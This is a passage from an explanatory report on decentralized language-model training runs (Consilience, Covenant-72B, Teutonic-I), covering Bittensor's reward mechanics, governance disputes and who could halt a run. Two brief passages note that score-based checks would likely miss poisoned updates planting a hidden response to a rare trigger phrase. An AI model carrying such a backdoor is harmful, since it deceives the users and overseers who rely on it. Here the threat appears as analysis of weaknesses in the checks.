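| Publication of weights | An account named PsycheFoundation for Consilience; Nous for Hermes 4.3 |
| Changes to the contract itself | Not publicly explained |

Some human decisions strongly affected how the models behave. Nous reports that Hermes 4.3 set a record on RefusalBench, which measures how readily a model helps with requests that other models refuse. Nous wanted the Hermes models to be more willing to help with such requests, and pursued this aim through the training recipe.

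Admission rules may differ between runs. Spheron, a company that rents out computing power, says a contributor needs a Solana wallet and must meet the particular run's authorization requirements. A future operator could presumably set those requirements loosely enough to make a run permissionless.

The last row of the table matters most for the claim that nobody is in charge. On Solana, whoever holds a program's upgrade key can replace its code, unless they have permanently given up that power. *Democratizing AI* describes the coordinator in detail but does not identify who holds this key, or who can manually create, pause or cancel a run. If one company holds the key, it could change the rules during a run.

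### The company and the "foundation"

Nous Research, Inc. is the only clearly identifiable legal entity behind Psyche. The software development company LambdaClass helps build the system, according to its announcement *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*.

It is unclear whether the Psyche Foundation is a registered foundation, or whether it has directors independent of Nous. An account called Psyche Foundation holds the project's code on GitHub, and an account with the same name published the Consilience weights on Hugging Face, but anyone can give an account such a name. The code repository is now called "nousnet", which suggests a link to Nous.

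### Who could have stopped a run

Solana runs on many independent computers, so a coordinator there is harder to shut down than a company's server. Nous calls the network "censorship-resistant" for this reason. But the training takes place on contributors' machines, and if enough of their owners had disconnected, the coordinator would have paused training until the minimum number of clients had joined again. Nous could probably have caused this by asking its approved suppliers to leave or by no longer approving machines. If the training text came from a server, whoever ran that server could also have halted the run.

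Restarting Consilience would have been easier than restarting INTELLECT-2. The model was small enough to train on a single server with eight data-center chips, and each client held the whole model. Saved versions were on Hugging Face, and the software was public. Contributors who disagreed with Nous's decision to move on could have set up a new contract and continued from the last saved version, if they had enough chips and could agree on who would run it.

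## Covenant-72B: a training run open to anyone on Bittensor

Covenant AI, a company that builds on the Bittensor blockchain, let anyone with a powerful enough server help train Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. From September 2025, participants could register without approval and earn tokens for training the model. Prime Intellect and Nous, by contrast, decided who could join their pretraining runs. Lidin and colleagues, most of whom work for Covenant AI, described Covenant-72B in 2026 as the largest decentralized pretraining run to date. It used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1.

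### How Bittensor pays for work

Bittensor creates new tokens and pays them out for AI-related work. In March 2026 it had 128 subnets (Maymin, 2026, *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*). Each subnet is a separate project with its own task, such as training language models or generating images. Contributors, called miners, do the work, and validators score it. Whoever registers a subnet owns it and sets its rules, according to Bittensor's *The network*. A subnet normally has 256 places for miners and validators combined. Once these are full, each newcomer replaces the lowest-ranked participant, though recent arrivals are protected for a time.

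The blockchain issues 0.5 TAO, Bittensor's main token, every 12 seconds, down from 1 TAO until December 2025. Maymin values these emissions at about $1.2 million a day at March 2026 prices. Subnets that attract more money from investors get a larger share. By default, according to Bittensor's *Emissions*, 18% of a subnet's payout goes to its owner, 41% to contributors, and 41% to validators and the people who back them. They all receive their shares in the subnet's own token, which they can exchange for TAO.

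A validator's influence depends on its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have deposited. When validators disagree about how much a contributor deserves, a formula called Yuma Consensus finds the highest score supported by validators with about half the stake and lowers any higher score to that level. Suppose validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake want to give a contributor 60%, 20% and 10% of the rewards, respectively. Only 40% of the stake supports 60%, while 75% supports at least 20%, so the first validator's score drops to 20%. A validator with a small stake therefore can't inflate a contributor's rewards by itself, but one with more than half the stake sets the maximum score alone.

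### One round of training

Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3, also called Templar. Each contributor started a round with an identical copy of the model and trained it for 30 steps in a fixed 20-minute window, on text the system assigned to that contributor. At the standard setting, a step covered 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, so each contributor processed about 12 million tokens per round.

The contributor's software then calculated how the model had changed, compressed the result and uploaded it to an online folder that the contributor rented from the internet company Cloudflare. Each contributor posted its folder's location and a read-only key on the blockchain. A validator downloaded the updates, scored some of them and chose at most 20. All the contributors downloaded the chosen updates, averaged them and applied the result, so they all started the next round with the same model.

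The blockchain carried none of this bulky data. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) give two practical reasons for using cloud storage: contributors don't have to set up connections through each other's firewalls, and every upload has a reliable time stamp. They concede that the system is then only as reliable as the cloud provider. The run therefore depended on one American company for its communication.

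### Compressing the updates

The method for producing and shrinking the updates is called SparseLoCo. It takes the long stretches of independent training from DiLoCo and adds very heavy sparsification. With θ for the shared model at the start of the round and θ′ for the contributor's copy after 30 steps, the calculation is:

Δ = θ − θ′

total = Δ + 0.95 × e

sent = the 64 largest values in every 4,096 of the total, rounded to 2 bits each

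new e = total − sent

new θ = θ − α × (average of what the chosen contributors sent)

Here Δ is the pseudo-gradient, which is the change in the model with the sign reversed, so the last line subtracts it. The term e is what the contributor left out of its earlier messages, and α sets how far the shared model moves. Covenant AI kept α at 1 for most of the run.

A smaller example shows what e does. Suppose a contributor sends only the largest of every four values, without rounding it. In the first round the values are 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so the contributor sends 0.9 and keeps the rest in e. The next round's pseudo-gradient is 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Adding 95% of the remainder gives 0.3, 0.78, 0.29 and 0.195, so the contributor sends the second value. If a parameter keeps changing a little in the same direction, the changes add up in e and are eventually sent.

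The software rounds each value it sends to one of four numbers, which takes two bits. It must also send the value's position in its block of 4,096, which takes another 12 bits. It sends 64 values per block, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits uncompressed, a 146-fold reduction. A more efficient code could shorten the positions, which make up most of the message, to about 7.4 bits each, but Covenant AI found that the encoding took too much extra work. Contributors also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times less than with uncompressed exchanges at every step. The equivalent figure for INTELLECT-1 was 400.

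The remainder e may explain how a model can learn from 1.6% of each update. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) think it acts much like DiLoCo's momentum, because both carry information from earlier rounds forward. In their tests on a 512-million-parameter model, removing DiLoCo's momentum raised the prediction error from 2.76 to 2.87. SparseLoCo has no such momentum, yet its error was 2.70 when it sent 3.1% of the values and 2.79 when it sent 0.8%. Conventional training reached 2.69.

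Covenant-72B's setting lies between those two, so these results suggest a small loss compared with conventional training. But the test model was about 140 times smaller than Covenant-72B, and nobody has trained an equivalent of the larger model conventionally for comparison.

Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that no node downloads faster than 500 megabits per second or uploads faster than 110. A compressed update for a model of this size is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 20 of them at 500 megabits per second would take more than ten minutes. If the limit applied to each of a node's eight chips, the download would take about 80 seconds, close to the reported time. A contributor would then have needed a connection of around 4 gigabits per second, which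 is common in data centers but rare in homes.

### How Gauntlet scores a contribution

TOPLOC checks whether a contributor ran the right model, and Nous planned to have two machines repeat the same work. Covenant AI's scoring system, Gauntlet, does neither. A validator applies a contributor's update to its own copy of the model, at reduced strength, and measures whether the model gets better at predicting a sample of text:

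score = prediction error before the update − prediction error after it

If an update lowers the model's error from 2.500 to 2.498, its score is +0.002. An update made of random numbers would usually make the model worse and get a negative score. Unlike TOPLOC, which verifies a procedure, Gauntlet pays for results, so contributors may change the software, process extra text or tune their own settings, and they earn more if this improves their updates.

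Testing an update this way is slow, so validators test only a few in each round (five, in an earlier run). Scores also vary between rounds, even for a contributor that does the same thing every time. The order of contributors within a round is more reliable, so validators rank those they tested and use the ranking to adjust each one's long-term rating, with a formula designed for multiplayer games.

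Copying is the obvious way to cheat, because all updates are stored in folders that anyone can read. A contributor could download someone else's update, resubmit it before the window closes and collect a reward without training anything. It could also register under five names and submit the same update under each.

To guard against copying, Gauntlet assigns each registered identity its own text and tests the update twice, once on that text and once on text picked at random. Training on a passage makes a model better at predicting that passage in particular, so an honest update should score higher on the assigned text. A copied update comes from training on the original contributor's text, so it should do no better on the copier's assigned text than on any other. A single comparison is unreliable, so the validator keeps a running average of which score was higher. This average rises above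 zero for an honest contributor but stays near zero for a copier. Gauntlet multiplies the long-term rating by this average, which leaves a copier with almost nothing.

The 2025 version of Gauntlet also subtracted the lowest score from every score and squared the results before dividing up the rewards. A contributor whose score after that subtraction was twice another's earned four times as much, so someone with ten chips did better to combine them in one strong entry than to register ten weak ones.

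Validators check many more contributors using tests that take less compute. They penalize contributors whose updates are late, missing or in the wrong format. They also compare a few numbers from each contributor's copy of the model with their own to find copies that no longer match. In the 2025 version, each failure cut the contributor's running average by a quarter, so five failures in a row would remove about three-quarters of it. This also lowers the ratings of contributors who earn a good rating and then switch off their machines, relying on it.

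### Attacks that scores alone cannot stop

A contributor may want to damage the model and not care about the reward. According to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an attacker disrupted the whole subnet one Christmas Day by sending updates with enormous values, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. A single update like this can ruin an average before the validator can lower the attacker's rating. For Covenant-72B, the software scaled every contribution relative to the median size so that none could dominate the average.

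Lidin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that some malicious behavior might go undetected. Because Gauntlet scores updates by how much they improve predictions, it would probably miss one that improved predictions on ordinary web text while also teaching the model a hidden response to some rare phrase. Each average includes up to 20 contributions, so an attacker would have to get such updates accepted many times, but could do so over time if they kept scoring well.

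There is decent evidence that Gauntlet works when contributors want to earn money. In the earlier run, anonymous contributors trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. It scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, 71.4% on PIQA and 59.2% on ARC-Easy, compared with 51.0%, 71.9% and 58.9% for a conventionally trained model with the same number of steps. The contributors may have used more text, since their run used an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens and the conventional one used 120 billion.

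### Who took part

On average, 24.4 contributors submitted an update to Covenant-72B in each round, and 16.9 updates made it into the model. Covenant AI adjusted the rewards to always keep a few more contributors than places, so that a spare could replace anyone who dropped out. Each contributor used eight chips, so 16.9 contributors amount to about 135 chips in use at a time. That is only slightly more than the 112 at INTELLECT-1's peak, but Covenant-72B used Nvidia's B200s, which are newer and much faster than INTELLECT-1's chips.

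At least 70 different identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because a Bittensor identity can pass from one owner to another. But one party can also hold several identities, a practice Gauntlet tries to make unprofitable, so the number of separate people or companies could be higher or lower than 70. Their names are not on record.

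The figure of 1.1 trillion training tokens is also an estimate, so even the run operator can't state the training compute exactly. Contributors send only updates, so nobody else can see how much text they have processed. *Checkpoint-One*, Covenant AI's progress report from early in the run, explains that the company multiplies the number of active contributors by the standard workload and corrects for failed uploads. When the company noticed that contributors had found ways to work faster, it shortened their time windows, partly to keep the estimate reliable.

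### Results, and how dated they are

Covenant AI compared Covenant-72B with two conventionally trained models of similar size: Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, trained on 2 trillion tokens, and K2 from 2024, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion. The table also includes Covenant-72B's scores from before its final phase of pretraining. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Covenant-72B before final phase | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
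|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.2 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| PIQA | 82.2 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |

Covenant-72B outscored K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. It scored far higher than earlier decentralized models, more than doubling INTELLECT-1's score on MMLU.

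Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, but it was behind both rivals on this test until the final phase of training. For the last 14 billion tokens, just over 1% of the total, Covenant AI replaced most of the web text with selected material, more than a quarter of it examples of instructions and answers. MMLU rose by 4.6 points, while four of the other six scores fell slightly. The gain is real, but it reflects the choice of text at the end more than the three months of training over the internet. As with INTELLECT-1, the effect of decentralized training can't be isolated because the rivals were trained on different text.

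Covenant AI then made a chat version of the model, with similarly mixed results. It followed instructions much better than the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, scoring 64.7% on IFEval against their 45.5% and 40.7%. But on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored 63.9%, below K2's 79.0%.

By 2026, matching these models was no longer much of an achievement in itself. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". He contrasts the roughly 160 chips used to train it with the tens or hundreds of thousands used for leading models. It was also trained on short passages of 2,048 tokens, though the chat version can handle 8,192.

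In October 2026 the Marin project, which has modest means, released Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active for any one token. Snowball was trained on 10 trillion tokens, nine times as many as Covenant-72B, but took only about a quarter of the compute because so few of its parameters are active. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) places even Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size. Covenant-72B used all of its parameters for every token, which made it easy to compare with K2 and LLaMA-2 but was by then a compute-intensive way to train a model.

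### What was open and what was not

Unlike with INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, anyone could contribute to Covenant-72B without permission. Contributors needed only an account on the blockchain and a storage folder. The finished weights, several versions saved during the run and the chat model are available under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use.

The hardware requirement kept most people out, because a competitive contributor needed a data-center server with at least eight B200 chips or the equivalent. Contributors also needed skill. In the earlier, smaller run, those who used the standard software without improving it lost their places, as Learn Bittensor warned newcomers. The best contributors to that run could earn up to 28 TAO a day, or about $9,700 at the March 2026 price. Costs and earnings on this scale are those of a small business, so I expect most participants were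 professionals or companies with spare servers.

Covenant AI made the decisions about the model. It chose the architecture (similar to Llama 3), the training text (mostly DCLM, a large collection of web pages), the learning rates and the length of the run. It also changed settings while the run was under way:

- Around local step 80,000, it stopped lowering the learning rate for 13,500 steps, because fewer contributors had turned up than expected and the run would need more time to reach its target.
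- Around local step 110,000, when progress had stalled, it reduced α from 1 to 0.65.
- It revised the reward rules to discourage late uploads and contributors falling out of step.

Contributors controlled their own machines, so they could in theory ignore such changes. But a contributor who applied a different α would have ended up with a different model from the validator's, failed the checks and lost its income. The scoring rules therefore let Covenant AI enforce these changes without having to approve contributors or give them orders.

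According to Lidin and colleagues, the company also fine-tuned the chat version outside the network, on about 15 billion tokens. TAO Daily's *Templar and Gradients Deliver Covenant72B Production-Ready DeAI Model* instead credits a collaboration with Gradients, another Bittensor subnet, and describes the whole process as free of central control. Both accounts could be true if there was more than one fine-tuned version. The technical report is the better source for the chat model with the published scores, and it doesn't mention Gradients.

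Covenant AI had a commercial plan behind the run. Its chief executive, Sam Dare, was offering "Training as a Service" to companies, universities and government agencies, according to School of Crypto's *Covenant AI*. Covenant AI would be these customers' contracted supplier, regardless of who owned the chips.

### Who ran the main validator

Several validators can score contributors on a subnet, and Yuma Consensus combines their scores to determine the payments, but the model itself depended on one validator. In the design that Lidin and colleagues published in 2025, the validator with the largest stake supplies the list of accepted contributors and the official copy of the model, which newcomers download. They present this as a simplification that a later version could remove. Covenant AI confirms that the largest validator, "or the most trustworthy one", still maintained the official copy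 during the Covenant-72B run, so its operator could decide whose work went into the model.

Neither the papers nor the progress report names the operator. The evidence points to Covenant AI, though none of it is conclusive:

- Covenant AI writes that "we've experienced validator instability", including machines running out of memory, and that it made improvements to keep the validator going. This reads like a team describing its own server, but a developer might also write this way about software that a partner runs.
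- After the run, the subnet withheld 95% to 100% of contributors' rewards while the team prepared its next one, as the title and text of TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* indicate. On Bittensor, this happens when validators assign the contributors' rewards to the subnet owner's accounts. The team could therefore count on validators with most of the stake, whether or not it ran them.
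- At the time of the earlier run, Learn Bittensor listed model storage and parts of the governance as still centralized.

Covenant AI most likely ran the main validator itself or had a close partner do so. If a partner ran it, Covenant AI still wrote the software that determined what the validator accepted.

The operator of this validator could have halted the run if it had stopped publishing the list of accepted updates. Cloudflare could have halted it by closing the storage accounts, if it had known what they were for. Neither could have taken back the model, because every contributor held a complete copy and Covenant AI published saved versions during the run. A group of contributors could have appointed a new validator and continued, but they would have needed another way to get paid, since the emissions went to Covenant AI's subnet. This situation never arose because the run was already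 over when Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, which Tao Times covered in *Breaking of the Covenant*.

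## The April 2026 dispute over who controls Bittensor

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. He said the network's central promise, that "no single entity controls it", was a lie. He called its governance "decentralization theatre" and accused co-founder Jacob Steeves, known online as Const, of controlling the network in practice, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant AI then owned three subnets: Templar, where it had trained Covenant-72B; Basilica, which supplied computing power; and Grail, for later stages of training.

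Both men had money at stake, so neither is a neutral witness. But the dispute and its aftermath provide evidence about who could change a subnet's work, income and rules.

### The three keys behind every upgrade

A program sets the rules of Bittensor's blockchain, including how many tokens it creates and who receives them. Whoever can replace the program can change any of these rules. That power belongs to the Triumvirate, a group of three keys held by the Opentensor Foundation, according to Bittensor's *Governance*. The foundation created Bittensor and appoints the group's members, and a change needs two of the three signatures, according to Bittensor's April 2026 documentation. The foundation also still controlled the machines that process the blockchain's transactions. The TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* reports that the foundation planned to spread these machines among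 several organizations.

Other participants used to have a formal check on the Triumvirate. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes a Senate of the validators with the most backing, which had to approve proposals by majority vote. By mid-2026 the developers had removed the Senate from the software, and there was no voting on the blockchain.

Dare was therefore right that a very small group could rewrite the network's rules. It is harder to establish whether Steeves controlled that group. He had stepped down as the foundation's chief executive in February 2026, but said that "not much will change" because he would still be on the same calls, according to The TAO Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation*.

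A website called Tao Papers appeared on the day of Dare's announcement with an analysis of 41 network upgrades since 2023. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reports the site's main claim that 38 of them came from infrastructure under Steeves's control and that the other two keyholders signed within minutes. If this is accurate, the other signatures look like a formality, though the keyholders could also have signed quickly because they had already discussed the upgrades in private. The site's timing also suggests that its makers sided with Dare.

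### Four accusations and Steeves's replies

Steeves answered Dare's specific accusations the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports:

| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant AI's subnets | He can't suspend emissions. He sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they were not running, which affected emissions as any sale would |
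| He removed the team's power to moderate its community channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the power. Dare remained a moderator |
| He deprecated the team's infrastructure (declared it obsolete) without consent | "Not even sure what this one means" |
| He used large, visible token sales as pressure | The sales were "not large", at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he has the right to trade |

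He did not respond to the broader claim that he controlled the Triumvirate and that Bittensor's governance was a facade.

Steeves admitted the moderation he was accused of and disputed only the reason for it. He evidently had more authority over the chat server than a subnet owner did, but this gave him no control over training. The accusation about infrastructure is too vague to test.

The TAO Daily reported that Templar was withholding nearly all of its contributors' rewards in early April, which supports part of his reply about emissions. But the subnet may have been between runs rather than abandoned.

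### How selling tokens cuts a project's income

Steeves could have reduced the subnets' emissions without any special power. Each subnet has a pool containing TAO and the subnet's own token. Buyers put TAO into the pool and take tokens out, while sellers do the reverse, which lowers the token's price. From November 2025 to June 2026, sales also reduced the subnet's share of newly created TAO, according to Learn Bittensor's *Emission* (2026). The share depended on net inflow, meaning the TAO that buyers put in minus the TAO that sellers took out:

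subnet's share = its average net inflow ÷ the sum of all subnets' average net inflows

An average below zero counted as zero. Taostats' *Tao Flow* gives the average a half-life of 30 days, so the effect of a sale halves in a month. This is the simplest version of the rule, and the official formula in *Tao flow injections* also allows a different cutoff and an exponent that favors the leading subnets.

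Suppose a subnet has an average inflow of 100 TAO a day and all the others together have 900. It gets 10% of the 3,600 TAO the network creates each day, or 360 TAO. One holder then sells tokens for 2,000 TAO in a day. Each day's trading counts for about 2.3% of the average, so the average falls to about 54 and the subnet's share to 5.7%, or 205 TAO a day. This TAO goes into the subnet's pool, not directly to participants. Participants earn the subnet's token and need the pool to exchange it, so less TAO in the pool makes their earnings worth less.

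Steeves's sales could therefore have done the harm Dare complained of even if, as Steeves claimed, he had no privileges beyond those of other holders. His figure of less than 1% isn't enough to measure that harm, which depends on how large the sales were relative to the subnet's usual inflow. Another subnet owner, known as Fish, defended Steeves but said he had sold roughly 5% of his token holdings. The blockchain records both trades and uses of the Triumvirate's keys, so an investigator could check whether anyone had used the keys to cut off the subnets. The records would also show when Steeves sold, but not whether he meant to punish Dare.

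### Dare's own sale

Within hours of the announcement, Dare sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, according to The TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026). The whole network takes ten days to create that much TAO. TAO's price fell 15% in two hours, from $338 to $285, and later fell to around $262. Templar's token lost about 60%, according to The TAO Daily's *Is Subnet 3 a Buy Right Now?*. Dare's accusations and his sale came so close together that their effects on prices can't be separated.

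Many in the community called the exit a "rug pull", in which a project's founder cashes out and abandons its investors. Some of the harshest critics objected to the way Dare left but still thought he had a point about governance. The sale doesn't show whether he was sincere, because he would have had good reason to sell whether he believed that one man could ruin his subnets or simply wanted the money.

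Other subnet owners defended Steeves. Will Squires, whose company Macrocosmos operates three subnets, said that Steeves had funded Templar, written its first incentive system and hired its first team members, according to The TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*. Fish added that Steeves had given Dare the owner key to Templar for free. These defenders' businesses depend on Bittensor. They meant to show that Dare was ungrateful, but their accounts also suggest that Templar was less independent of Steeves than its separate ownership implied.

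Dare said the team would continue working on decentralized training elsewhere. Some people who had worked on Templar's training moved to Pylon, a network run by OpenAgents, according to OpenAgents' *OAPN #3*. IQ.wiki reports that Covenant AI is building its own computing marketplace, but its article is unreliable and dates the company's withdrawal to both 2024 and 2026. Covenant AI does not appear to have released another large model since leaving.

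### A subnet that ran against its owner

Steeves predicted that the exit would produce the first Bittensor subnets to "run headless", meaning without an owner's team. At the time, nobody could take a subnet's owner key away from its holder, so Dare kept receiving the owner's 18% of Templar's payout after leaving.

Holding the key did not give Dare control of the work. Within four days, Steeves had replaced Templar's training system with a new project, Teutonic, while Dare still held the key, according to The TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026). Steeves urged people not to buy the subnet's token in the meantime, because Dare could still take money out of the pool.

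The takeover was possible because validators decide what contributors earn. If validators with most of the stake switch to different software, contributors have to follow or lose their income, whatever the owner wants. Steeves later said in The TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers* that after a hostile takeover, validators could likewise refuse to cooperate with the new owner, who would then have a key but no working system.

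After the owner's team left, Steeves chose the new training method and set the goals, so "headless" was a poor description of the result. For assigning responsibility, he had become the run operator.

### Ownership through locked tokens

On the night of Dare's announcement, Steeves also promised "lock-based subnet ownership", which would let token holders replace a subnet's owner. Holders lock their tokens in support of a candidate, who gains a score called conviction. The score starts at zero and grows slowly, so nobody can gain control overnight by buying many tokens. It approaches the number of locked tokens, reaching 63% of that number after about 43 days and 86% after 86 days.

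*The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) describes how the mechanism took effect in July 2026. It applied only to subnets more than a year old. If total conviction on such a subnet exceeded 10% of its outstanding tokens, the candidate with the most conviction became the owner. An upgrade in August excluded some tokens from the total, such as those the network itself owned. Another later that month raised the threshold to 18% and required a candidate to exceed it alone, according to Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026).

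A challenger whose supporters permanently lock 20% of the eligible tokens would need about 99 days to pass 18%, if the total stayed the same. The owner's locked tokens count in full immediately, so an attentive owner with enough tokens can always stay ahead. The mechanism mainly threatens owners who have stopped paying attention or sold their tokens, as Dare had.

Takeovers are also expensive. Bittensor calculated a median cost of 3,915 TAO, or about $1 million at the April price, for the 88 subnets old enough to qualify. On 21 of them, the pool couldn't supply enough tokens at any price. No challenger was ahead of the owner on any of the 88.

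BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Conviction Mechanism* (2026) objects that the system favors people who already hold the most tokens, including Steeves and other early insiders. Steeves, one of Templar's largest holders, said he would lock all his Templar tokens and hand the subnet to a team drawn from its contributors. It is unclear whether Dare's owner key has since changed hands.

### The Triumvirate after the dispute

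In February 2026, Bittensor's developers were already working on a system to replace the Triumvirate's direct control, according to The TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*. The TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that Steeves said in May that the new system would arrive that summer and that the foundation would then dissolve. A June draft of Bittensor's *Governance* described the system as live from June 24. But Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated in August, says the system was not yet in use, and none of the upgrades up to October in Bittensor's *Releases* introduces it.

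Under the plan, only about 20 approved people could propose a change, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to accept it within seven days. Up to 32 voters, drawn from the largest validators and the owners of the most valuable subnets, would then have one to two days to object. The change would go ahead unless at least 51% voted against it.

Meanwhile, the Triumvirate kept upgrading the network. In June, critics complained that a new rule on what happens to tokens when a subnet fails had come without a vote or broader public discussion, according to The TAO Daily's *No More Free Lunch on Failed Subnets*.

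Another change that month based emissions on the average price of a subnet's token instead of on inflows. A large seller can still reduce a subnet's income by pushing down the price. The new formula also gives less weight to subnets that withhold rewards from contributors. Withholding 95%, as Templar did in early April, cuts a subnet's weight to a twentieth.

A week before Dare's exit, the foundation transferred nine code repositories, including Bittensor's main tools for users and developers, to a new organization called Latent 11. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) argues that the transfer concentrated control rather than spreading it. Publishing code is not enough to change the blockchain's rules, because that still requires the Triumvirate's signatures.

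### Whom an investigator would approach

An investigator trying to stop a training run on Bittensor would do best to start with the operators of the validators that hold most of the subnet's stake. These operators decide which work counts, and the takeover of Templar suggests that they can change or end a run against the owner's wishes. The registered owner is easier to identify but may have little control. Dare could leave with $10 million and keep collecting the owner's share, but he couldn't prevent a different run from starting on his subnet.

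Any two members of the Triumvirate could also stop the payments by changing the network's rules. While it ran the machines, the foundation could presumably halt the whole blockchain. Either step would remove the contributors' income but not switch off their computers or delete their copies of a model. A large token holder can make a run less profitable but can't order anyone to stop.

Steeves had more influence than his formal position suggested. He was no longer the foundation's chief executive and did not own Templar, but he had a new run going there within days. People still dispute whether he also directed the other keyholders and whether he sold tokens to punish Dare. An investigator would need evidence of who actually controlled the three keys, and private messages from the time of the upgrades and the sales.

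## Teutonic-I: a model built by competition

Steeves replaced Templar on Subnet 3 with Teutonic, a project whose contributors train separately. Each one downloads the best model so far, trains it privately by any method, and submits the result as a challenger. If the challenger is clearly better at predicting text, it becomes the model that later contributors start from. A ten-week contest run this way produced Teutonic-I, an open-weight model with 8.6 billion parameters, in August 2026.

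### Picking a winner instead of averaging

Covenant-72B's contributors had to synchronize their work because the software averaged their updates in every round. According to The TAO Daily, Steeves told the community in April that this system had forced everyone onto the same hardware and left them little to optimize. This was somewhat exaggerated, since contributors could change their software, but they did need a powerful server and a fast connection. Teutonic contributors can use any chips and work at any pace, and they need the internet only to download one model and upload another.

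The drawback is that the contest can't combine improvements made at the same time. If ten contributors improve the same model in different ways, the contest keeps only one result.

Under the April rules, whoever had trained the current best model, called the king, received all of the subnet's emissions until somebody beat it. "All" presumably meant all of the contributors' share. The other contributors paid for their own computing and earned nothing.

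Bittensor had tried contests before. Macrocosmos distinguished "decentralized competition" from "decentralized training" in a white paper on an earlier subnet for pretraining. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) reports that contributors to that subnet produced models of up to 14 billion parameters. Teutonic-I still counts as decentralized training in the broad sense, because many independent parties supplied the hardware for one model, although they did so in turns.

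### One duel, step by step

The model card for Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a description published alongside the weights, explains how a challenger became king. An evaluator program picked passages of 2,048 tokens from a pool of more than four trillion tokens and ran both the challenger and the reigning king on them. It chose the passages using a code from the blockchain entry that recorded the submission. Contributors presumably couldn't know this code beforehand, so they couldn't train on only the passages that would be used in the test.

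For each passage, the evaluator calculated:

improvement = king's prediction error − challenger's prediction error

The challenger had to improve by more than 0.0015 on average, with a margin to allow for chance. An improvement that small would raise the probability a model gives the correct next token from 20% to about 20.03%, for example.

The margin came from a method called the bootstrap, which estimates how much an average might have differed with another sample. Suppose a duel uses 10,000 passages, as in April, and the challenger's average improvement is 0.0030. It does better on some passages and worse on others, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

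1. It draws 10,000 values at random from the list of improvements, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages them.
2. It does this 10,000 times. Most of the averages fall between 0.0024 and 0.0036.
3. It sorts the averages and finds the value that only 0.1% of them fall below (the significance level of 0.001). This is roughly the tenth lowest, or about 0.0021.
4. Because 0.0021 is more than 0.0015, the challenger becomes king.

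A challenger with an average improvement of 0.0020 and the same spread would lose because its lower bound would be about 0.0011, even though it is almost certainly better than the king. The test was strict enough that lucky wins must have been rare. If every challenger had been exactly 0.0015 better than the king, only about two would have won by chance.

But the test measures only how well a model predicts text from the evaluator's pool, so like Covenant AI's Gauntlet, it would probably miss a hidden response to some rare phrase. The risk is greater here because a single winner supplies every parameter of the new king, rather than one update that is averaged with others. Training by later winners might weaken such a response, but nobody was required to check for it.

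### Seventy days of duels

The contest ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026, and included 2,163 duels. Challengers won 203 of them, or 9.4%, so there were almost three new kings a day, and each lasted about eight hours on average.

The organizers published king 191, from August 1, as the best. Twelve later kings had each beaten their predecessor, so winning duels evidently did not always produce a model the organizers preferred. Dendrite Holdings doesn't explain the choice. One possible reason is that the organizers adjusted the mixture of test texts as the models improved, and a later king may have improved on the new mixture while getting worse at something else.

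Dendrite Holdings compares Teutonic-I with several models, including Covenant-72B and Quasar 10B, an earlier model with the same type of architecture from the developer SILX AI. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Teutonic-I | Quasar 10B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.29 | 49.63 | 67.11 |
| ARC-Challenge | 63.82 | 41.89 | 56.83 |
| HellaSwag | 79.42 | 62.37 | 80.61 |
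| GPQA | 33.98 | 25.84 | 30.03 |
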